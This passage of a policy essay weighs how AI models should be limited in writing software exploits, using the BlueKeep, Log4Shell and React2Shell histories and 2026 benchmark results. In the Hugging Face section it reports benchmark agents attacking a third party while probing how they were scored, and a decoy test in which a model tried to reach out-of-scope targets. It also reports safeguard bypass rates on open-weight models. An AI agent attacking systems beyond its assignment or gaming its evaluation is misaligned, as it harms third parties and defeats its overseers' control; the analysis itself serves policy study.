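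Prices also suggest that buyers value reliability. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates that governments and criminals pay about ten times what software makers pay for reports of flaws, largely because they are buying exploits that work dependably. Some customers specify whether crashes are acceptable. But the labour is not very expensive. Assuming a salary of $150,000 a year, Ablon and Bogart put the average cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit at about $30,000, not counting equipment or failed attempts.

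### BlueKeep in 2019

BlueKeep was a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows service for controlling a computer over a network. It let an attacker run code on some older versions of Windows without logging in. Microsoft released a patch on 14 May 2019. According to TechTarget's *BlueKeep Windows Remote Desktop flaw gets PoC exploits*, the security company McAfee and the exploit dealer Zerodium could both crash a vulnerable machine by 19 May. Two days later McAfee described an exploit that ran code, but it kept the code private because it considered publication irresponsible. By the end of the month, several crash scripts were on GitHub, according to MalwareTech's *Analysis of CVE-2019-0708 (BlueKeep)* (2019).

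SANS Internet Storm Center's *An Update on the Microsoft Windows RDP "Bluekeep" Vulnerability (CVE-2019-0708)* called a reliable exploit "non-trivial" but warned administrators that they probably had no more than a week before one became public. They had much longer, and that summer Sophos' *BlueKeep PoC demonstrates risk of Remote Desktop exploit* reported that the public code could still only crash Windows, although Sophos had built its own exploit that could open a command shell.

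The first public exploit, a Metasploit module, came out on 6 September, 115 days after the patch. Rapid7, which runs Metasploit with outside volunteers, explains in *Initial exploit PR for BlueKeep* (2019) that the researcher Sean Dillon supplied a proof of concept earlier that summer, which a group of contributors then tested and extended.

The module worked only on 64-bit versions of Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2, and the server version needed an unusual setting. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) explained that users had to specify the target's version and memory layout, and that a mistake would crash the machine. Rapid7 published the module partly to get other people's help in making it more reliable.

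Attackers used it anyway. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) reports that crashes of the Remote Desktop service rose from 10 to 100 a day, starting on the day of the release. In late October, decoy computers set up by the researcher Kevin Beaumont began to crash, 10 out of 11 of them according to Nexus Decode's *BlueKeep attacks are happening, but it's not a worm* (2019). Beaumont shared a crash dump with the security company Kryptos Logic, whose researchers traced it to the attackers' code and a mass exploitation campaign. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) adds that the dump was too small to show exactly why the machine had crashed.

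According to a news report reposted by Geeks.fyi (2019), Dillon later found that the exploit probably failed on machines with a patch for Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors. He hadn't installed the patch on his test machine, so he had never seen the crashes. He proposed a fix in November, almost six months after the first crash scripts.

When the exploit didn't crash a machine, the attackers installed cryptocurrency mining software on it. They were already running such campaigns without BlueKeep and had little reason to care which computers they compromised. Nexus Decode judged that the attackers lacked the skill to improve the public exploit. It isn't clear how many machines they compromised with it, because Microsoft warned that a successful BlueKeep attack might leave no obvious traces.

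McAfee could run code within a week of the patch, and the public waited 115 days partly because companies kept their working exploits to themselves, so the delay doesn't measure how hard the exploit was to write. BlueKeep also took longer than most flaws to get a public exploit. Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development* matched 11,079 public exploits to known vulnerabilities and found that they appeared on average 37 days after the patch, though it counted code of any quality. The module itself is better evidence for a gap between stages 3 and 4, because several experienced people worked on it for weeks and it still crashed many of its targets.

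### Metasploit's rankings and honest testers

Penetration testers want reliable exploits at least as much as intruders do. Metasploit has ranked its exploits since 2009, when Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.3.3 Exploit Rankings* introduced a way to block any exploit below a chosen rank. Metasploit's current documentation defines seven ranks.

| Rank | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Never crashes the service |
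| Great | Has a default target, and detects the right target or checks the version first |
| Good | Has a default target that is the common case for the software |
| Normal | Otherwise reliable, but needs a specific, less common version that it can't reliably detect |
| Average | Generally unreliable or difficult, but succeeds at least 50% of the time on common platforms |
| Low | Succeeds less than 50% of the time on common platforms |
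| Manual | Succeeds 15% of the time or less, or is useless until the user configures it |

Memory-corruption exploits almost never qualify for Metasploit's top rank, so an exploit for the file-transfer flaw could normally rank no higher than Great. The BlueKeep module could not have met the requirements for Great or Good when it came out, because the user had to choose the target. A script that works one time in twenty would rank as Manual, which Metasploit describes as "basically a DoS" (denial-of-service attack).

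Rapid7 (2012) told testers that exploits in the top two ranks were safe to use on production systems. Rapid7's *Using Exploits* explains how to set a minimum rank for automated attacks so that they are unlikely to crash the client's systems.

An AI developer that wanted its model to refuse to write reliable exploits would have to set a threshold for reliability. Any threshold would be arbitrary, and the model often couldn't tell whether an exploit exceeded it. A script that works 95% of the time on one build and never on any other is unreliable across the internet but very reliable against a client or victim who runs that build. The success rate can also change when the code doesn't, as it did when Dillon's exploit was used on machines with the Meltdown patch.

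Refusing to improve the 5% script would also leave the hospital's tester without a tool he could safely use, while someone with 10,000 targets could already use the script to break into hundreds of servers. The refusal would do most to stop a careful intruder who wasn't skilled enough to finish the exploit himself, though it would do less if he could get another model to test and repair it.

If the developer stopped treating reliability as a weapon feature, the feature-based line would begin at stage 5, with the harmful payload. The model would then write a stranger an exploit that worked on nearly every unpatched file-transfer server, as long as the exploit only opened the calculator.

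## What AI agents achieve when they can test their own exploits

Making an exploit reliable mostly means running it, finding out why it failed and changing it. AI agents can now do this, and in 2026 several research teams measured how well agents do it. In May, the strongest model tested could exploit nearly half of a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. By September, OpenAI had reported a perfect score on the same test.

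### The test-and-revise loop

Suppose a user gives an agent the crash script for the file-transfer server, the server's source code and a copy of the server on an isolated machine. The agent then repeats four steps.

1. Write. The agent changes the script to fit its current guess about how the flaw behaves.
2. Run. It sends the new file name to the test server.
3. Read. It checks whether the server crashed, where in the program it crashed and what was in memory at the time.
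4. Revise. It corrects the guess, restarts the server and tries again.

Repeated testing suits exploit work because a program can check the result. A test might place a secret value where only an intruder's code could read it, and the agent succeeds when it submits the value. The agent can also crash its own copy of a server repeatedly without being detected, whereas each crash on a live server could give an intruder away.

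The test can also determine how far the agent goes. If the test passes once the calculator opens on one build, the agent can stop at stage 3. If the test runs the script against twenty versions of the server, with different memory addresses each time, the agent has to produce a stage 4 exploit to pass. In both cases the user may only have asked the agent to make the tests pass, which is an ordinary programming request, so the agent can turn a crash into a reliable exploit without anyone mentioning reliability.

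### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. The agent received each flaw's patch, a short description, the source code and debugging tools. V8's usual defences were on, including a sandbox that confines damage to the part of memory holding a web page's objects. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

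The benchmark scores 16 capabilities in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent reaches the faulty code. In the next, it triggers the flaw, which corresponds roughly to stage 1. The two middle tiers cover control over memory, first inside the sandbox and then beyond it (stage 2). In the top tier, the agent takes control of the program's execution and runs its own code (stage 3). Scoring is fully automatic, and the agent can submit unlimited attempts.

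Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. A turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to a given stage in at least one run.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
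| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

In May, the public models could often trigger a V8 flaw but almost never escape the sandbox. A rule against writing exploits for targets this hard would have withheld very little from their users, because the models could not write them. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, could write such exploits. Its successful runs usually finished between turns 110 and 200.

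The software around the models made some difference. With Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 completed an exploit for one flaw at a cost of $17.80. In another set of runs, the test software sent the agents reminders, for example to keep going if they stopped early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 8 instead of 16.

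ExploitBench requires some reliability. It runs each submission three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. Agents submitted 429 scripts that relied on fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit. But Lee and Brumley warn that the benchmark uses one known build per flaw and doesn't test whether an exploit works on other builds. It also leaves out useful payloads, evasion and persistence.

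One of Mythos Preview's exploits suggests that the model can also do some of the work of making exploits reliable. The Anthropic report *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a V8 flaw from 2023 for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same approach but dismissed it as too complex.

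### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the step from demonstration to exploit more directly. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent an input that triggers a real flaw, which the agent must turn into an exploit that runs code without permission. The tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped with access and some of the runs.

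Agents had two hours per task, with the target's main defences switched off. The researchers then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each agent had solved.

| Model | Solved without defences | Still solved with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
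| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits. In one task with the defences off, GPT-5.4 turned a five-line input that crashed only a debugging build of V8 into an exploit that ran code on the normal build. It could not do so with the defences on. However, results under the two-hour limit understate what the best model can do. When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving tasks, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

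Agents often broke in through a different flaw from the one they were given. Mythos Preview ran unauthorized code in 226 tasks but used the assigned flaw in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 did so in 210 tasks and used the assigned flaw in 120. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it concluded that the assigned flaw was unexploitable and looked for another. This is a problem for a rule based on a flaw's age, because a user who asks for an exploit for an old, widely patched flaw could receive one for a flaw nobody has reported.

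### Astra and the newer flaws

OpenAI reported on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model may have seen the answers in its training data, because the benchmark's 41 flaws are public and people have written about how to exploit them. It therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On these, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit chain, which memorized answers can't explain.

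OpenAI's specialists also led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an exploit chain that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it went from an account with few rights to full control. It isn't clear how much the specialists contributed, so these tests are weaker evidence of what Astra can do alone.

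Anthropic has reported similar progress on software outside these benchmarks. It acknowledged at the time that its earlier Claude exploits for Firefox worked only in a test setting without the browser's sandbox. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits that ran code. It also built 8 full exploit chains from 21 Windows kernel patches without access to the source code. These results are relevant to the argument that a patch gives attackers the information they need before customers install it.

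Users may not need much expertise. Anthropic says its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote system and had a working exploit the next morning. Most of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Epoch AI, a research organization, examined whether claims about Mythos Preview were exaggerated and cited reports from companies that had early access. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model on par with elite security researchers, though it said the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both said the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit.

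### What people can get without special access

Most of these results don't describe what an ordinary user can get. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through programs that switch off the usual filters for approved research. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent had issued any commands. OpenAI obtained Astra's benchmark results with Daybreak Blue access, and the public never had access to Mythos Preview.

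GLM-5.3 is different because anyone can download it. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced the model in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed the download for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards.

Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The model built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic counted attempts, while Lee and Brumley counted flaws, so the 56 can't be compared directly with their 18 of 41. The two tests probably also used different settings, because Mythos Preview succeeded in more than a fifth of all attempts in Lee and Brumley's runs but in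 about one in seven of Anthropic's. The Lee and Brumley rate follows from the model typically succeeding in two of its three attempts on each flaw it could exploit.

The benchmark may make the two models look closer than they are. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in only 4 of 100 tasks, though its predecessor and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved none. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. The same article reports that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems.

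*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was set.

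Other Chinese models also had weak safeguards. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits. CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. It also noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist hostile prompts well. Anthropic showed this with a modified copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less often but kept most of the original's ability.

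Under the uplift rule, a developer has reason to relax its limits for flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit, but not for attacks that Astra can complete and GLM-5.3 can't. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can download GLM-5.3 too.

### What is still difficult and what it costs

The open-weight models still fail most of the time. GLM-5.3 failed in 88% of its ExploitBench attempts, even though each flaw was known and had a patch to learn from. The limits of the best hosted models are harder to identify because Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, and the benchmark can't measure ability beyond that.

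The Linux kernel was the hardest target in ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 had the best result, solving 22 of 193 kernel tasks with the defences off. Many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and the kernel's memory and builds vary in the ways that make stage 4 slow for human experts. Neither benchmark measures whether a finished exploit works across a range of versions and settings, so the evidence that agents can reach stage 3 is much stronger than the evidence that they can reach stage 4.

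Some failures happen because the agent stops too soon. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studies early stopping on ExploitBench by comparing runs that end when the agent chooses to stop with runs that continue from a summary of earlier work. A low score may therefore reflect how researchers ran the agent as well as what the model can do.

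At the reported $203.93 a run, three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per ExploitGym task, or about $260 per success without defences. Both costs per success are far below Ablon and Bogart's estimate of $30,000 for a human-made exploit, though that estimate included finding the flaw.

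In Anthropic's cheapest example, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known flaw. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time, $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and 20 minutes of human attention. This was a single success that started from public information, so it doesn't show what an average attempt would cost.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents "compromised a third party's systems". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

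The incident shows that an agent can write an exploit and use it in the same run. An agent that tests its own exploits runs everything it writes, so a permitted test and a crime may differ only in which machine the code targets. All three rules for judging requests assume that a person asks for code, receives it and then decides what to do with it. At Hugging Face, no user had to ask for an attack on the company or receive a finished exploit first. A developer that lets agents test exploits therefore also has to control which machines they can reach, whatever kind of exploit it allows them to write.

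OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened the isolation, network controls and monitoring around it. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the danger was greatest in the kind of setting researchers use to measure what a model can do.

OpenAI also turned ExploitGym's hardest tasks into a simulated test with decoy targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never tried to get into them.

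## Flaws whose demonstration is already an attack, and the use of harmless payloads

Many flaws can be exploited without the weeks of reliability work that memory corruption can demand. Suppose the file-transfer server has a second flaw, on a page where customers look up past transfers. The server inserts whatever the customer types into a command for its operating system, so a stranger can add his own command. A tester can prove the flaw exists with one request that makes the server return its own name, and a thief can steal the stored files by changing only the command in that request.

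This request doesn't depend on memory addresses, should work on nearly every installation that has the flaw, and leaves the server running. Its development also doesn't start from a crash. The first demonstration is already at stage 3 and usually meets the requirements of stage 4 with little or no further work. Exploits for flaws like this usually get Metasploit's top rank, which memory-corruption exploits almost never reach.

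### Where the proof gives the access

The second flaw, a command injection in several GeoVision devices, lets a remote attacker run system commands without logging in. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of flaws that attackers have used, includes it. Someone who uses the flaw to run even a harmless command has already gained the ability that the catalog entry describes.

In database injection, the visitor's text likewise becomes part of a query to the program's database. A tester might request the database's version number, while an attacker would request the customer records. CISA lists a flaw of this type in FortiWeb, a product firms buy to protect their websites.

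Unsafe deserialization is a flaw in how a program turns incoming data back into objects. If the program doesn't check the data properly, a sender can craft an object that runs a command when the program rebuilds it. Here again, a tester demonstrating the flaw sends nearly the same data as an attacker exploiting it.

Proving an authentication bypass means getting in, for example by reaching an administrator's page without a password. An exposed secret, such as an access key that a programmer left in public code, doesn't require an exploit. The surest way to check whether the key still works is to use it, as an attacker would.

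Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money, can have flaws in their logic, such as one that might let a borrower withdraw the same deposit twice. Nothing crashes and no foreign code runs, because the contract does what its programmers wrote. On the live contract, the transactions that prove the flaw also take the money. A careful researcher runs them on a private copy of the blockchain, but anyone who sees those transactions could send them to the live contract.

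Some of these flaws are harder to exploit than others. A deserialization attack may depend on which components the application contains, and a filter in front of the server may block a request that would otherwise work. Finding the right input can also take an expert days. But once one person has found it, others can usually copy it, and two cases show how quickly this happens.

### Log4Shell, December 2021

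Log4Shell was a flaw in the logging component Log4j. When a Java program logged text of a certain form, Log4j could fetch code from a server named in the text and run it.

Researchers at Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021, and GreyNoise's *Exploit activity for Apache Log4j vulnerability* (2021) dates the first patch to 6 December. According to TechTarget (2021), the public learned of the flaw when an anonymous researcher tweeted a link to a PoC on GitHub. Graham-Cumming and Martinho, in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure*, put the tweet at 14:25 UTC on 9 December. The network company Cloudflare, whose data they used, recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw nine minutes later.

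Mass exploitation attempts followed within about a day. Cloudflare blocked an average of 5,483 requests a minute on 10 December and 27,439 a minute on 12 December. Some attackers had known about the flaw earlier, since Cloudflare found three attempts or scans from 1 December and Cisco found activity from 2 December. But The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021) reports that mass exploitation began on the weekend after the PoC.

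The PoC probably did a lot to start the rush. However, the same tweet announced the flaw and supplied the code, so the dates don't separate the code's effect from the announcement's. Counts of blocked requests also overstate the damage, because they include scans and attempts that would have failed. ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* reports that the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, later found that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted.

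### React2Shell, December 2025

The two effects are easier to separate in the case of React2Shell, because the first working public PoC came about 30 hours after the announcement. Lachlan Davidson, an independent researcher, found the flaw in React Server Components and reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025. The patch and the announcement came on 3 December. The deserialization flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, and according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025), an attacker could exploit it with a single request, without logging in.

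Most of the code published on the first day did not work. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that many supposed PoCs worked only if a site's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, which would be unsafe on any site. The real flaw did not require this. Miggo, a security company, blames much of the confusion on the patch, which mixed the fix with many unrelated changes in about 700 lines. Baines (2025), in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, describes the first wave as almost entirely useless AI-generated code.

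Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services saw many attackers trying public PoCs that could not succeed against real sites. Amazon also saw attempts by two groups linked to the Chinese state. Cloudflare recorded exploitation attempts within hours of the announcement, but it isn't clear how many of the earliest could have worked.

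Rapid7 confirmed a working public exploit at 4:30 pm US Eastern time on 4 December, according to its *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Davidson released his own PoCs several hours later, and a Metasploit module also appeared. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue at 10 am the next day.

JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's incident-response centre, describes a series of break-ins on one server. The first intruder installed cryptocurrency mining software just over nine hours after Rapid7's confirmation. Over the next two days, others added a second miner, backdoors and remote-control tools. More than 100 internet addresses sent the server requests that looked like attempts to use the flaw. The owner discovered the break-ins only when a user reported the defaced website.

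For this flaw, at most a day or two passed between the release of a working public PoC and successful attacks by several groups. Cloudflare's filters counted 582 million matching requests between 3 and 11 December, but that figure includes requests from defenders. Some of the most common tools in the traffic identified themselves as security scanners, and one carried the name of a company's own security team.

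GreyNoise wrote of "weaponized proof-of-concept exploits" for Log4Shell, and Rapid7 used almost the same words for React2Shell. The phrase is accurate for flaws of this kind, though it sounds contradictory. The feature-based line would have allowed a model that understood React2Shell to give any stranger a working exploit on 3 December, a day before the public had one, provided the exploit ran a harmless command. Infosecurity Magazine gives one count of more than 77,000 vulnerable internet addresses around that time.

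### How many exploited flaws are like this

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) offers a way to estimate the share. MITRE, a US non-profit that classifies software flaws, analysed 182 entries in CISA's catalogue from June 2024 to June 2025 and ranked the most important types.

| Type of flaw | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | 20 |
| Missing authentication | 11 |
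| Unsafe deserialization | 11 |
| Code injection | 7 |
| Authentication bypass | 6 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 10 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) | 7 |
| Memory corruption, three types combined | 32 |

The first five rows add up to 55, or 30% of the 182. A mailing-list message by Joe, apparently using the same data, adds four cases of database injection, which raises the share to 32%. Reading a forbidden file proves a path traversal flaw and may also steal a password, so path traversal often belongs here too. Including it raises the share to 38%. The three types of memory corruption account for 18%. These shares are approximate because one flaw can count under two types.

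Memory corruption looks more important in the catalogue as a whole than in the 2025 additions alone. UZCERT, Uzbekistan's incident-response team, counts 182 cases of the two main types of memory corruption in the whole catalogue, against 155 for command injection and deserialization together. Cyble, a threat-intelligence company, found deserialization behind 14 of the 2025 additions, compared with 11 and 10 for those two types.

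CISA's catalogue is also incomplete. Gale (2026), in *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security*, notes that the catalogue gained 245 entries in 2025, while VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 884 flaws. MITRE (2026) warns in *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* that defenders may struggle to detect when authentication flaws are exploited, so the catalogue may undercount them. Leaked keys and smart contracts usually don't appear in the catalogue, because it covers flaws in products.

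Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports CISA's finding that 41.5% of the catalogue consists of "stubborn weaknesses", types that have been common nearly every year since 2019. These include memory corruption, so the figure doesn't measure how many flaws are easy to exploit. The review also cites an older MITRE category, the "unforgivable" vulnerability, which comes from a well-known mistake and has a trivial exploit. Three of today's ten most common types would have met that standard in 2007.

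A reasonable estimate is that for about a third of the flaws attackers use, a good demonstration is close to a finished exploit. The original file-transfer flaw belongs to a smaller group, where turning a crash into a reliable exploit takes many steps. The estimate counts flaws rather than break-ins, and a single flaw such as Log4Shell can produce millions of attempts.

### Conventions for making a demonstration safe

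Researchers have several customary ways of limiting what a published or demonstrated exploit can do.

| Convention | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the calculator | Damage to the test machine | The exploit can usually run other commands |
| Writing a marker file | Doubt about whether the code ran, without touching anyone's data | The same access, plus a file that someone has to remove |
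| Calling back to the tester's server | Changes to the target's files | The callback may prove only that the target made contact |
| Omitting a step | Use by readers who can't supply the step | Experts can restore it |
| Delaying release | Attacks on customers who haven't installed the patch | Other people may work out the exploit first |

The first three conventions replace a harmful payload with a harmless one. This protects the machine under test but does very little to control what the next person does with the code. In command injection, for example, the harmless command sits where a harmful one would go, and an attacker needs only ordinary computer skills to replace one with the other.

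A payload meant to be harmless isn't always harmless. A callback for Log4Shell could come from a machine that nobody meant to test, because companies copy their logs from one system to another. The Cyber Post reports that Cisco's researchers saw delays between attackers' scans and the callbacks, and thought that log collectors and similar systems might be responsible. A tester with permission to probe one web server could therefore run code on a machine belonging to a different department or company.

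Permission matters as much as the payload. The message on the defaced Japanese server warned readers in four languages about React2Shell and told them to install the patch. JPCERT/CC found similar warnings on other sites in Japan and abroad. Whoever left them may have meant to help, and the defacement did lead the owner to discover the miners and backdoors. But it was still an intrusion, and the same exploit could have delivered any of the other intruders' tools.

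Harmless payloads don't do much to prevent reuse of memory corruption exploits either, but there the payload is a small part of the work. Calif, a security company, had Claude write an exploit that escapes from a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The program is about 1,500 lines long and ends by opening the calculator. An attacker who wanted it to do something else would keep nearly all of the code. Replacing the payload sometimes takes effort, because the exploit may have room for only a very short command.

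Omitting a step can protect more. An exploit for the original file-transfer flaw could leave out the part that learns the server's memory layout. Readers could still see that the flaw was real and where it was, but to use it they would have to do work that can take an expert days or weeks. The whole exploit for the lookup-page flaw is one short piece of text, and if enough is left out to stop a novice, the rest no longer demonstrates the flaw. Jang's broken ProxyLogon script falls in between, since other researchers got it working with some adjustments.

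Delay works for any type of flaw as long as nobody else finds the exploit. In January 2025 the research company watchTowr explained how to exploit a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access product but withheld the exploit program until the 16th, according to its *Exploitation Walkthrough and Techniques* (2025). Davidson also withheld his React2Shell code to give people time to patch, but they gained little more than a day. He released it after others had published working versions and, as Cyble reports, after Google had built a variation of his PoC into a scanner.

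### What a model does to an omitted step

A model that can run the code may be able to restore what the code's author left out. In another test by Calif, Claude worked on a memory-corruption exploit for rsync, a common program for copying files between machines. Claude found and fixed five problems without a conventional debugger. The exploit wrote its first marker file about 90 minutes after Claude started with an empty test machine.

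This is one case, chosen and published by the people who ran it, and Claude itself reconstructed the timeline from file dates and logs. The work would have taken longer against a target with stronger defences. But each of the five problems was the kind of obstacle a researcher might once have deliberately left in a published script. If a model can remove such obstacles in an afternoon, leaving them in protects against people who have no suitable model or whose model refuses to help.

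That makes the protection depend partly on AI developers. The feature-based line would permit such repairs. A developer that instead blocks exploit development would have to recognize the program as an exploit, even if the user asks only about an error message.

Models can also shorten the time gained by a delay. Calif describes an agent's work on a flaw in Apple's file-sharing code. The fix was easy to understand, but the cause lay in about 800 instructions of complicated parsing, which Calif says is usually the slow part for humans. React2Shell is evidence that models can fail at such work, because the first day's AI-generated exploits were based on a misreading of the patch. But those exploits came from whatever models people were using in December 2025, and Mythos Preview has since built working exploits from Firefox patches.

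For injection flaws, a model hardly reduces the work of restoring a harmful payload, because that already took almost no effort. It can still save an attacker work in building the rest of the attack. After the first working React2Shell exploit appeared, people did some of that work in public. By noon on 10 December, Baines and his colleagues at VulnCheck had accepted 128 exploits on GitHub as genuine and rejected 127. One that appeared that day could load Godzilla, a tool that criminals use for remote control, into a server's memory, which many security products don't check. By then, attackers had been installing backdoors for four days.

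### Checks that stop short of exploitation

A defender often needs to know only whether a server has the flaw, and can find out without exploiting it. The simplest way is to compare the installed version with the list of affected versions. A better check sends a request that patched and unpatched servers answer differently, but that runs no command on either. Baines describes tools for React2Shell that do this. VulnCheck files them as information leaks, because they go beyond a version check but don't execute code on the server.

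For React2Shell, Davidson praised one set of these scanners as very effective at finding unpatched sites. An AI developer could reasonably let its model write such a check for anyone, and GPT-5.5 already offers ordinary users a version scanner when it refuses to write an exploit. The check would give a hospital's network administrator most of what she needs. It would also help an attacker somewhat, by producing a list of targets. Cloudflare saw suspected state-linked groups using public scanners to look for vulnerable sites, but they still needed an exploit to get in.

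Checks can produce false positives as well as false negatives. Some hosting companies had protected their customers' sites against React2Shell in ways that a scanner couldn't detect, so those sites were safe in practice even if they ran a vulnerable version. Davidson thought many bug bounty reports based on scanner results were false alarms. He said he had no method to share that would show for certain whether a site was exploitable, and advised anyone in doubt to patch.

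Missed flaws are more dangerous. Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, includes its own copy of React, so many programs that list a site's components didn't detect that the site was affected. The broken PoCs caused a similar problem, because a developer who saw one fail against her own site could conclude that the site was safe when a genuine exploit would have worked.

For most owners, a check is enough reason to install a patch, because patching is much less trouble than a break-in. A check is less convincing when the repair is disruptive. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 5 December Cloudflare caused a significant failure of its own network while changing its systems to detect and block React2Shell. A hospital that has to take a server offline during working hours to patch it may want proof that an attacker can get in. A software maker may also want proof if it thinks its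 other defences make the flaw harmless, as Intel told Ferguson.

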